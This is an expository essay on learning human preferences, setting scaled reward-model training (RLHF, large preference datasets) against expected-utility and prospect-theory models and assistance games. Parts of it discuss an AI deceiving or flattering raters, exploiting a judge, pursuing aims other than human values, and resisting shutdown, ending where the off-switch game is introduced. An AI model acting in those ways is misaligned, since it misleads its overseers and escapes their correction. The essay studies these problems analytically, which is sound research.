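# Scaling data and compute versus theory-driven models for learning human preferences

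## Two ways to learn what people want

An AI system that serves people needs some model of what they want. Nobody can write out such a model in full, so developers have the system learn it from evidence, most of which consists of choices. For example, a user picks the better of two chatbot answers, a driver takes the coast road although the motorway is faster, or an investor turns down a bet. In each case, the system has to infer what the person wanted from what they did.

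Researchers disagree about how models should learn human preferences. Some would collect as many human judgements as possible, use as much computation as possible, and let a large neural network find whatever pattern the judgements contain. Others would build the model on a theory of choice, which is an explicit account of how people's wants produce their actions. They usually propose expected utility maximisation, which comes from economics and philosophy. Some researchers combine the two approaches, using theory to give a network a starting point that data then correct. The dispute is partly about engineering, but it is also about what a choice is evidence of, and answering that question requires starting with the theory.

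### Preference, utility and expected utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person prefers one option to another when the first is more desirable or choice-worthy to that person. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is just a disposition to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take it to be a judgement that explains the choice, which would allow a person to choose something they don't prefer. A system that learns from clicks has direct access only to people's choices.

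A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. If someone can rank a finite set of outcomes without gaps or loops, such a function always exists, but its numbers show only the order, so 1, 2, 3 would do as well as 1, 2, 300. Theorists use lotteries to measure strength of preference. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a ticket that leads to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is raised until she no longer cares whether she gets the ticket or a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful, so the numbers can't be compared between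 people. Two travellers may share the ranking and the figure of three quarters even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

The traveller's number already presupposes a way of valuing lotteries. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

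Why value a lottery by this sum, and not, say, by its worst outcome? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s. They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility, for some function u, if and only if those preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
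- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B, as with the traveller's ticket.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both.

Each condition is disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, so she ends up with what she started with but less money. In experiments, people violate independence more than the other conditions, and many philosophers doubt completeness. The theorem establishes that a function u exists for anyone who meets the conditions, but it does not imply that the person has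 u in mind. It also does not restrict what u can depend on, so another person's welfare can count as much as money.

### The hundred-dollar gamble

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) begins with a choice between a sure $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $100. The gamble's expected payoff is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as the sure option. A person who cared only about average payoff would be indifferent, yet most people take the sure $0.

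This refusal does not by itself refute expected utility theory, since utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so each additional dollar matters less. With $1,000, she would pay about $5 to avoid the gamble. With $50,000, she would pay about ten cents. The theory thus permits the refusal, but it implies that anyone of moderate means would be nearly indifferent to the gamble, and people dislike such bets much more than that. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) judged the asymmetry between gains and losses "far too extreme" to be explained by income effects or ordinary risk aversion.

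The two psychologists had proposed a different explanation more than a decade earlier. Expected utility theory describes a $20 bet on a coin as a choice between present wealth and an even chance of that wealth plus or minus $20, a description that Kahneman and Tversky (1984) called psychologically unrealistic, because people think of small outcomes as gains and losses and not as states of wealth. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, set out first, keeps the shape of the expected utility sum and replaces both of its ingredients:

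V = π(p₁)·v(x₁) + π(p₂)·v(x₂) + … + π(pₙ)·v(xₙ)

Here v measures the value of a gain or loss relative to where the person now stands, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The function π turns probabilities into decision weights, which are generally lower than the true probabilities except when those are small. Suppose a loss weighs twice as much as a gain of the same size, so that v(100) = 100 and v(−100) = −200. In this simple form of the theory, both outcomes of the gamble get the same weight, w, because each has probability one half. The gamble's value is then 100w − 200w = −100w, which is negative for any positive w, so the theory predicts that the person will choose the sure $0. Distorted probabilities don't affect this choice, but they matter for lottery tickets and insurance, where small probabilities are overweighted. Yechiam (2018) points out that loss aversion also predicts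 that people offered two even bets with different stakes will take the one with the smaller stakes.

### From choices back to wants

Expected utility and prospect theory, as stated so far, give the option a person values most. Real people waver, and the same person may accept a bet on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. A system that learns from choices therefore needs what this field calls a human model, a rule that connects wants to choices, including the choices that go against the wants. The most common one in AI research is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

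P(choose a) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)) + exp(u(c)) + …]

With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the best about 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. Where there are only two options the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

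If two options have equal utility, a person picks each with probability 0.5. If their utilities differ by 1, she picks the better option with a probability of about 0.73, and if they differ by 2, about 0.88. The rule gives utility a unit, which the traveller's scale lacked, by defining one point as the gap at which a person picks the better option about 73% of the time. But this unit measures how consistently she chooses, and she may choose very consistently between things that hardly matter to her.

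The conclusions a system draws from the same data depend on its human model. Suppose a man refuses the hundred-dollar gamble in 73 of 100 offers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sure $0 is worth one point more to him than the gamble. If the system assumes expected utility, it will attribute that point to a sharply curved utility for money, and it may treat him as cautious about everything. If it assumes prospect theory, it will attribute the point to the way he weighs losses and predict that he will behave differently when he sees no possible loss.

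A person's beliefs are also unknown. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries with stated probabilities, but a woman who goes for a walk without an umbrella may not mind the rain or may not expect any. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences over a rich enough set of options satisfy a somewhat longer list of axioms, they determine both a probability function for her beliefs and a utility function for her desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that set includes acts nobody could perform, such as a stroll that ends in a miserable soaking whether or not it rains. An observer will never see most of the choices needed to recover a person's beliefs and desires this way.

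Two techniques apply these ideas. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system to produce outputs that people rate highly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how it works for language models. Workers, usually with detailed instructions, compare completions that a language model has written for the same prompt. Developers often reduce each judgement to a pair, one completion chosen and one rejected, and discard how much better the chosen one was. They train a reward model on these pairs, typically a language model with its output layer changed so that it returns a single score, r, for a piece of text. Training minimises log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the worker's choice. The paper prints the exponent with the opposite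 sign, evidently by mistake. This penalty is 0.31 when the chosen completion scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Finally, the language model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the studies from 2020 to 2022 that the paper cites, reward models and people agreed on roughly 60 to 75% of comparisons.

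Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, without asking for comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell devoted a paper to the inverse problem in 2000. In one common form, the algorithm uses an assumed human model to predict how someone with each candidate reward function would behave, and favours the candidates that make the observed behaviour probable. The driver on the coast road chose badly if her reward function counts only minutes, but well if it also counts the view. If the human model assumes that people never err, a reward function that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour. Boltzmann rationality avoids this trivial answer because it predicts that someone with such a reward function would choose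 at random. Lambert and colleagues consider inverse reinforcement learning highly related to reward modelling but note that the RLHF literature rarely mentions it, which they attribute to the engineering path by which RLHF became stable.

### The two approaches in 2019, and the range between them

At a machine learning conference in 2019, Bourgin and colleagues presented slides comparing "Two Approaches". Behavioural scientists observe behaviour and then build a theory of it. Machine learning can be very effective but needs a great deal of data. Cognitive models, which are psychologists' theories, need less data but improve more slowly as it accumulates. Most behavioural datasets are small enough that theory has the advantage.

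According to the paper, psychologists typically develop their models on hundreds of data points or fewer. Participants cost money, and people differ so much that a stable average requires many of them. Theorists also don't know in advance which variables matter, so they isolate a few at a time over many studies, which keeps the datasets small. They mainly want to understand and explain, while machine learning researchers mainly want to predict. Bourgin and colleagues expected that, with enough data and a domain of manageable complexity, a network might rediscover parts of an established theory and add improvements too intricate to explain immediately. They proposed combining the approaches by training a network first on choices simulated from a psychological model and then on real ones.

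The theory that Bourgin and colleagues rely on is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model of choice between gambles. BEAST combines each gamble's expected payoff with the results of several rough mental shortcuts, such as treating all outcomes as equally likely or assuming the worst. Bourgin and colleagues treat expected utility as the benchmark from which people depart. Researchers who want AI systems to infer human goals more often build on expected utility itself, with Boltzmann noise to allow for error. Someone can therefore accept the case for one kind of theory, psychological or economic, and reject the case for the other.

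Neither approach exists in a pure form. RLHF is the standard example of learning from data at scale, but its loss function contains a small theory of choice. By using the Bradley–Terry model, developers assume that a single number captures the worth of an answer and that only the difference between two numbers affects the choice. It follows from these assumptions, without any data on A versus C, that if workers prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert adds that the method relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify fitting a single score, though he thinks that real preferences satisfy almost none of the theorem's conditions. Theory-driven models, in turn, need data. An economist who assumes expected utility can't deduce from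 the axioms whether the traveller likes Cardiff, and still has to estimate the traveller's utility function from what she does.

The two approaches are better thought of as ends of a range. Designers can specify more or less of the link between what people want and what they choose before seeing any data. The networks of Bourgin and colleagues are closer to the data end than RLHF is. They take in the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles and predict the share of people who will pick the first, and they need not represent utility anywhere.

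### Predicting choices and serving people

Arguments between the camps often confuse what a person will choose with what would serve that person. Expected utility theory has been used to address both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as an account of how people should decide, while classical economics often used it as an account of how they do decide. Evidence that people depart from the theory counts directly against it as a description, but counts against it as advice only if the departures are not mistakes.

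A system that manages a woman's savings might learn, without error, that she turns down any 50-50 bet in which she could lose $100 or win $120. If she is then offered a hundred such bets, one after another and independent of each other, a system that imitates her will refuse every one, although together they have an expected gain of $1,000 and about an 18% chance of leaving her with a loss. Refusing serves her if she cares about the pain of each loss in its own right, but not if that pain is a reaction she would overrule if she saw the hundred bets as a whole. A longer record of refusals would fit both explanations equally well. Bourgin and colleagues study prediction, but they do not claim that predictive accuracy should be the only test of a model of human behaviour, and they list explaining and interpreting behaviour among the other uses of such a model.

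In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which answer a worker picked. They then use its score as the target for the language model, which treats a prediction of choice as a measure of benefit. When a worker picks the more flattering of two answers, that choice is accurate data for predicting what workers pick but misleading data about what benefits them. Lambert describes a related "objective mismatch" in which developers select a reward model for its accuracy in classifying preferences, although they need it to produce a better-behaved language model.

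## The case for data and compute

The best-known argument for learning from data at scale is drawn from the history of AI and does not mention human preferences. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, and "by a large margin". He attributes this to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, which leaves adding their own knowledge of the problem as one of the few ways to do better. This helps at first and is satisfying. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge makes it harder to use that computation.

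### From chess to preferences

The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, once programs combined search with an estimate of how good each position was, which they learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes. Modern networks do much better with little more built in than convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

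Sutton's second lesson from these cases bears on preferences. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants designers to build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. His examples of what to leave out are simple ideas about space, objects and other agents. Someone who accepts this argument could add simple theories of preference to the list. Prospect theory describes choice under risk with one curve for value and another for probability. A woman choosing a flat weighs the light, the stairs, the neighbours and her mother's opinion, and a network trained on enough choices could represent all of these, along with influences that no theorist has named. On this view, expected utility resembles the cylinders built into early vision systems. The Bradley–Terry loss is more like convolution, because it builds in a little structure and leaves nearly all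 the content to be learned.

The analogy is weakest in how success is measured. The rules of chess determine who won, and anyone can check a transcript against a recording. A preference model can only be checked against more human choices, some of which may be mistakes. Sutton's history therefore supports a forecast that large networks will predict choices best, but it doesn't show that they will recover what people want. The supply of data also differs, because a Go program can generate as many games as its computers allow, while every new human judgement takes somebody's time.

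Sutton is unsure whether language models are an instance of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel told him that people cite the essay to justify making these models ever larger. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also put in lots of human knowledge and scale only up to the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another human-knowledge method that lost. When Patel asked why learning from experience could not begin with a language model, Sutton replied that it could in principle, but in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He offered this psychological explanation as speculation.

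This doubt applies only in part to learning preferences. In the interview, Sutton credits the success of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, to its not using human knowledge. AlphaZero could learn this way because the rules of each game determine who has won. No rule determines whether a user got what she wanted, so the scores a system needs to learn by trial and error to serve her have to come from people at some point. In this field, human judgements are what has to be learned, and Sutton's history includes no such case.

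### What scale improves

In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tried an early form of large-scale preference learning. They trained a model on votes from public forums before fine-tuning it on human comparisons, and found that it then made better use of a small number of comparisons. According to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Askell's team had only 5,000 human preference samples to experiment with and did not study how the forum training improves with scale.

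Four more recent projects have trained reward models on very different data. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, returned to forum votes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined and cleaned existing public collections of preference pairs. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, started with text written by language models and added human rankings later, a method they call POLAR. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used the messages people send after a chatbot answers them. Model size in the table is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

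| Project | Source of data | Amount of data | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Votes on StackExchange answers | 15 million pairs | 1.5 to 72 billion |
| Liu and colleagues | More than 40 public sources of preference pairs | 40 million pairs, 26 million after cleaning | 0.6 to 8 billion |
| Dou and colleagues | Text by 184 language models and checkpoints | 3.6 trillion tokens | 1.8 and 7 billion |
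| Peng and colleagues | Users' reactions in WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations | 186,000 rated answers | 4 and 8 billion |

Wang and colleagues built each pair from two answers to the same question, one with more net votes than the other. They chose StackExchange over Reddit and Quora after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each. In the same trial, a model trained only on the site's mathematics board predicted general chatbot preferences about as well as one trained on the whole site (62.9% versus 62.8% on one set of human choices). This gives some reason to hope that preferences share a structure that a large network can learn.

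They then tracked the loss on 12 test sets as data and model size grew. In the adversarial tests, one of two answers looks good but contains a planted error or misses the question. On these, the loss fell along a power law for models of every size, so each doubling of the data cut it by the same proportion. The objective tests pair a right answer with a wrong one, for example in mathematics or programming. The largest model improved on all six of these tests, and the smallest improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The subjective tests record which answer a crowd of users, a group of trained annotators or the language model GPT-4 preferred. On these, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

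This pattern is a problem for the data view. The objective tests mostly measure knowledge, since whether a program runs correctly does not depend on what anyone wants. Scale did not improve results on the tests that depend most on taste. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Their models relied less on length and formatting as they grew, while some of the judges continued to favour long, heavily formatted answers. When they corrected for four style features, the largest model beat the middle one on most of the subjective sets, but more training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question. The correction also made little difference to the results for the trained annotators, so style can't explain the plateau there.

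Two other explanations have different consequences. One is that people disagree. If two-thirds of people would pick answer A in every pair of a test, no model can predict more than about 67% of individual choices, even if it is built on a theory of choice. The other is that StackExchange voters and chatbot users like different things. In that case, more votes fit a model more closely to the wrong population's preferences, and the remedy is data that better matches chatbot users.

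Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They tested their models on human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. One of the subjective sets on which Wang's models stalled came from the same site. Their 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama reached 77.3% accuracy, while the best earlier open reward models in their comparison reached 64.2%. Disagreement therefore can't have capped accuracy in the sixties, unless test conversations also appeared in the training pairs. A model of the same size based on Qwen reached only 70.6% after training on the same pairs, so a good part of the gain depends on the starting network.

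The Llama-based model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2. All of these models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Liu and colleagues also compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models built on one base, and found that the variants with modified losses did no better on average than the original. Sutton would have predicted this result, though Liu and colleagues limit their claim to that family of models.

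The gains depended on the quality of the data as well as its quantity. In an experiment with an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the collection, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial small set. With cleaned pairs, scores rose steadily as the data grew, and about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model. Cleaning also showed that many public labels marked the worse response as better. When the team reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

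POLAR comes closest to what Sutton recommends, because its main training stage uses no standard of good and bad. Dou and colleagues took the opening of a text, had one language model continue it twice and had another continue it once. Their network learned to give a higher score to the two continuations by the same model than to a mixed pair. Afterwards they fine-tuned it on human rankings, so that it could score an answer by its closeness to a reference answer that people consider good. In the first stage, the loss L fell with compute C according to

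L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss by about 7.6%. The fit is close, but it comes from networks of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and the loss measures how well a network can tell language models apart. Applying the result to human preference requires a further inference.

After fine-tuning, the larger POLAR model predicted human rankings on science and technology questions with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best competitor. The test somewhat favoured POLAR, because each model had to pick the higher-ranked of two answers with the top-ranked answer available as a reference, and only POLAR had been trained to use references. (Dou and colleagues tried the competitors with and without the reference and reported the better result.) The smaller POLAR model did about as well on this test, but the larger one was more useful for training. A Llama model's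 average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 52.7 when the smaller model provided the reward, and to 56.3 when the larger one did. Leaving out the first stage also did little harm to accuracy but clearly reduced the benefit in training. Accuracy on comparisons can thus fail to reflect an improvement that comes with scale, and high accuracy does not prove that a reward model will be useful, as one would expect from Lambert's "objective mismatch".

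### From paid comparisons to AI judges and users' conversations

Paid comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers who follow the data view have turned to other sources. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. The model compares two answers using a principle, such as that the less harmful answer is better, and its judgments replace human workers' judgments as training data on harmlessness. The list is a small theory of good answers, written in ordinary language, but unlike expected utility it does not describe how a person's wants lead to choices.

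The Skywork pipeline mixes human and machine judgement. People first label a small set of pairs carefully. The team then trains a reward model on labels from language models and checks it against the human labels to find the pairs it gets wrong. Language models label new pairs that resemble those failures, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds yield about a million pairs, and the process then runs on tens of millions more without human involvement. The pipeline filters pairs partly with a separate reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

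Liu and colleagues measured how much each component contributes to a single round. Language models that worked without human examples improved the resulting reward model by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Showing them similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points compared with giving them none, and human cleaning improved the reward model by 2.3 points. The gain from human annotators also depended on their instructions. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points to a starting score of 71.0. Those who also received a task description and judging guidelines added 1.1 points, and those who followed the full protocol, which required them to look up facts and have code run, added 3.2.

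These numbers complicate the claim that designers should leave human knowledge out. The least useful human labels were the spontaneous ones, which were the closest in the experiment to bare preferences. The most useful came from people who applied written standards and checked the facts, and these labels record considered judgements about which answer is better. Much of what the benchmarks reward is correctness, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the protocol's designers had to decide what makes an answer good before annotation began, and their decisions carried over into millions of machine labels.

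Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages instead of commissioned comparisons. In a sample of 10,000 WildChat exchanges, about 82% of the messages that followed an answer expressed no opinion of it, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A language model sorted such messages into five grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The team counted a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval and dropped the messages that remained ambiguous, which left a four-point scale. For each answer, the reward model estimates the probabilities that satisfaction exceeds grades 1, 2 and 3, and the answer's score is one plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. These scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same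 prompt.

The results are respectable for so little data. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 on the hardest part of a benchmark that separates substance from style, compared with 62.8 for the best of the older reward models tested. It trailed several of those models in predicting human choices, and it is far behind Skywork's best models, which had about 140 times as much data. At equal data size, a model trained on reactions from ten times as many users consistently did better. This supports open collection over a small panel of annotators, although the method misses users who got a poor answer and left without replying.

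Conversations also contain reactions that a developer would not want a system to learn from, such as users' complaints when the chatbot had correctly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model find these complaints and corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. In a test of whether the smaller reward model favours justified refusals, its accuracy was 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. However, the corrections lowered its accuracy in favouring helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%. Because the complaints were accurate evidence of what those users wanted at that moment, somebody had to decide that they should not count, and collecting more conversations of the same kind could not have replaced that decision.

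### Whether language models already know what people value

A language model that recognises an unjustified complaint has evidently learned something about human values from its training text. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* draws on such abilities. Writers on AI risk, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, had long stressed how hard it would be to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people would. Barnett thought that GPT-4 came close to providing one. Asked whether a cleaning robot should burn a widow's old letters to clear her table, such a model answers much as a sensible person would, and it can do the same for many cases that no programmer foresaw. Barnett concluded that one part of the alignment problem, specifying the target, had proved easier than MIRI's writings suggested,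 and that its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that this solved alignment, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be incapable of understanding people.

MIRI researchers, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, replied that they had never thought the main difficulty was getting an AI to understand human values. They expected a highly intelligent system to understand what people value, and worried about how to make it care. On their account, a system can predict human values accurately and still pursue something else, just as a swindler may know exactly what his victim hopes for and use that knowledge to cheat him.

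The disagreement is about what developers can do with an AI judge that they can query whenever they like. If its judgments can serve as a reward, developers can use its knowledge of values to shape a system's behaviour, as training with AI judges already does. MIRI's researchers doubt that rewarding the right behaviour reliably produces a system with the right aims, because many different aims would lead to the same behaviour during training. Hard optimisation against a judge also tends to produce behaviour that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

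The reward-model experiments bear on whether language models can supply a usable account of what people value, but not on what a trained system is motivated to do. The corrected refusals in WildReward support Barnett, since a language model made a distinction that the raw data lacked. The 0.1-point gain from unaided AI judges in the Skywork experiment suggests that their judgments were less reliable than his argument requires, though Liu and colleagues note that stronger judges might have done better. Barnett's claim matters more than the question of motivation for the choice between data and theory, because if he is right, a designer can obtain a usable account of what people value without first formulating a theory of it.

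### Choosing methods by how they improve with compute

Sutton's lesson also suggests that alignment researchers should favor methods that improve with more computation over methods that work better now but have little room to improve. This matters more in alignment because the systems being aligned also grow with compute. A new language model may make an AI judge built on it more perceptive, but it does not improve the judgment of a team of paid annotators. By this standard, a hand-written model of human error seems to deserve low priority even if it is correct today, unless more computation makes it more accurate or extends it to new situations.

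The strength of the argument depends on how fast a method improves with scale. Suppose that a theory-based method has a fixed loss and that a scalable rival starts with a loss 50% higher. If the rival improves at the rate Dou and colleagues measured for POLAR, it needs about 140,000 times its initial compute to match the theory-based method. With a faster rate of improvement, it would need far less. The improvement also has to be in predicting preferences, and progress on a related task doesn't guarantee that. Wang's models kept getting better at spotting errors while their predictions of people's tastes did not improve.

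Patel suggested to Sutton that once AI systems match human researchers, the supply of researchers will grow in step with compute, and it might then make sense to have millions of them craft specialised solutions by hand. Adding compute would then be a way to build and test more theories of human choice, which would greatly weaken Sutton's economic objection to that work. Sutton was sceptical, and answered that AlphaZero had improved by relying on experience instead of expert help. But he then described the bitter lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history, which need not hold for the next 70.

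## The case for models built on expected utility

The systems in Sutton's examples improved at tasks whose goals were fixed in advance. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, start with a machine whose goal has not been specified. They propose that it treat whatever a person does as evidence about that person's unknown utility function, and choose the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence so far.

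In this proposal, the machine is designed to maximise expected utility, which accounts for much of the view's appeal. The proposal also assumes that the person comes fairly close to maximising expected utility. Most of the objections concern this assumption about human beings, which could be false.

### Asking, acting and doing nothing

Suppose a household robot finds a stack of old papers on a desk. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting them thrown out, which would be worth +10 to her. It assigns 0.4 to her wanting to keep them, in which case throwing them out would be worth −20. Asking costs 1, because it interrupts her, and she will answer correctly. The robot's options have these expected utilities:

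- Throw the papers out: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Leave them: 0
- Ask, then do as she says: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

The robot therefore asks. If it had acted on its best guess about her wishes, it would have thrown the papers out, because 0.6 is more than half.

The designers did not have to write a rule about when to ask. If p is the probability that she wants the papers gone, throwing them out is worth 30p − 20 and asking is worth 10p − 1, so the robot should ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.95. If throwing out papers she wanted had a utility of −200 instead of −20, the upper limit would rise to 0.995. The robot becomes more careful as the stakes rise, but only if it has numbers for how much each outcome matters.

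### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this idea. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the LessWrong forum, people at the time were considering a simpler plan, which was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI system to maximise the resulting reward function.

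The 2016 paper identifies two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it. The first is that the robot would want things for itself that it should want for the person. If it watches someone in the morning and correctly infers that she wants coffee, its goal should be for her to get coffee, not to have coffee itself. The second is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no one were watching. Making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. The person should explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and the robot should be able to ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

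Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, S, with a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both players act
- two sets of actions, one for the person (Aᴴ) and one for the machine (Aᴿ)
- a set of possible reward parameters, Θ, one of which, θ, describes what this person wants and is visible only to her
- a reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), that both players share
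- a prior, P₀(s, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, and which both players know
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy, πᴴ, can depend on θ, while the machine's policy, πᴿ, can depend only on what it has observed. Both players try to maximise the same expected return:

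J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the shared reward at step t, and the expectation covers the prior over θ and chance events in the world. In the case of the papers, θ has two possible values, with prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

Because the players share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the machine learns, although the definition mentions neither activity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would infer a clear preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she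 makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Under the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The team also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters. A robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from those that earned the most reward. An algorithm played the person, so the result shows how much good teaching can help but not how well users teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) simulates a cooking task in which the person sometimes does best to wait, because any ingredient she picked would probably mislead the robot about the recipe she has in mind.

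### What changes compared with RLHF

RLHF treats the people who judge answers as a source of scores outside the problem that the system solves. Two answers that look equally helpful to the raters therefore get the same score, even if one of them only fools the raters into thinking it helps. In an assistance game, the person is a player and the machine's payoff is the reward under her actual preferences, θ, so her approval matters only as evidence about θ.

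*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant whose reward depends on tests that the user can't see. The assistant gains reward by finding a bug she has missed, and none by hiding it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues also point out that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that are rated highly. An assistance game counts the reward over the whole interaction, so asking a question can lead to a higher reward later, as it did with the papers.

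The incentive to please the rater disappears by definition, because the game rewards the machine according to θ. But a developer training a real system has to compute that reward. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using simulated users with written goals and a second language model to judge whether the assistant met them. The judge sees the goal, so fooling the simulated user no longer helps the assistant, but fooling the judge might. They claim only that the incentive to deceive would be smaller.

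### Why a machine might accept being switched off

Whatever its fixed objective, a machine generally has a reason to keep running because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed adjusting a machine's utility function so that it would not resist shutdown, but at best this left the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead look for conditions under which a machine does better by leaving the switch alone.

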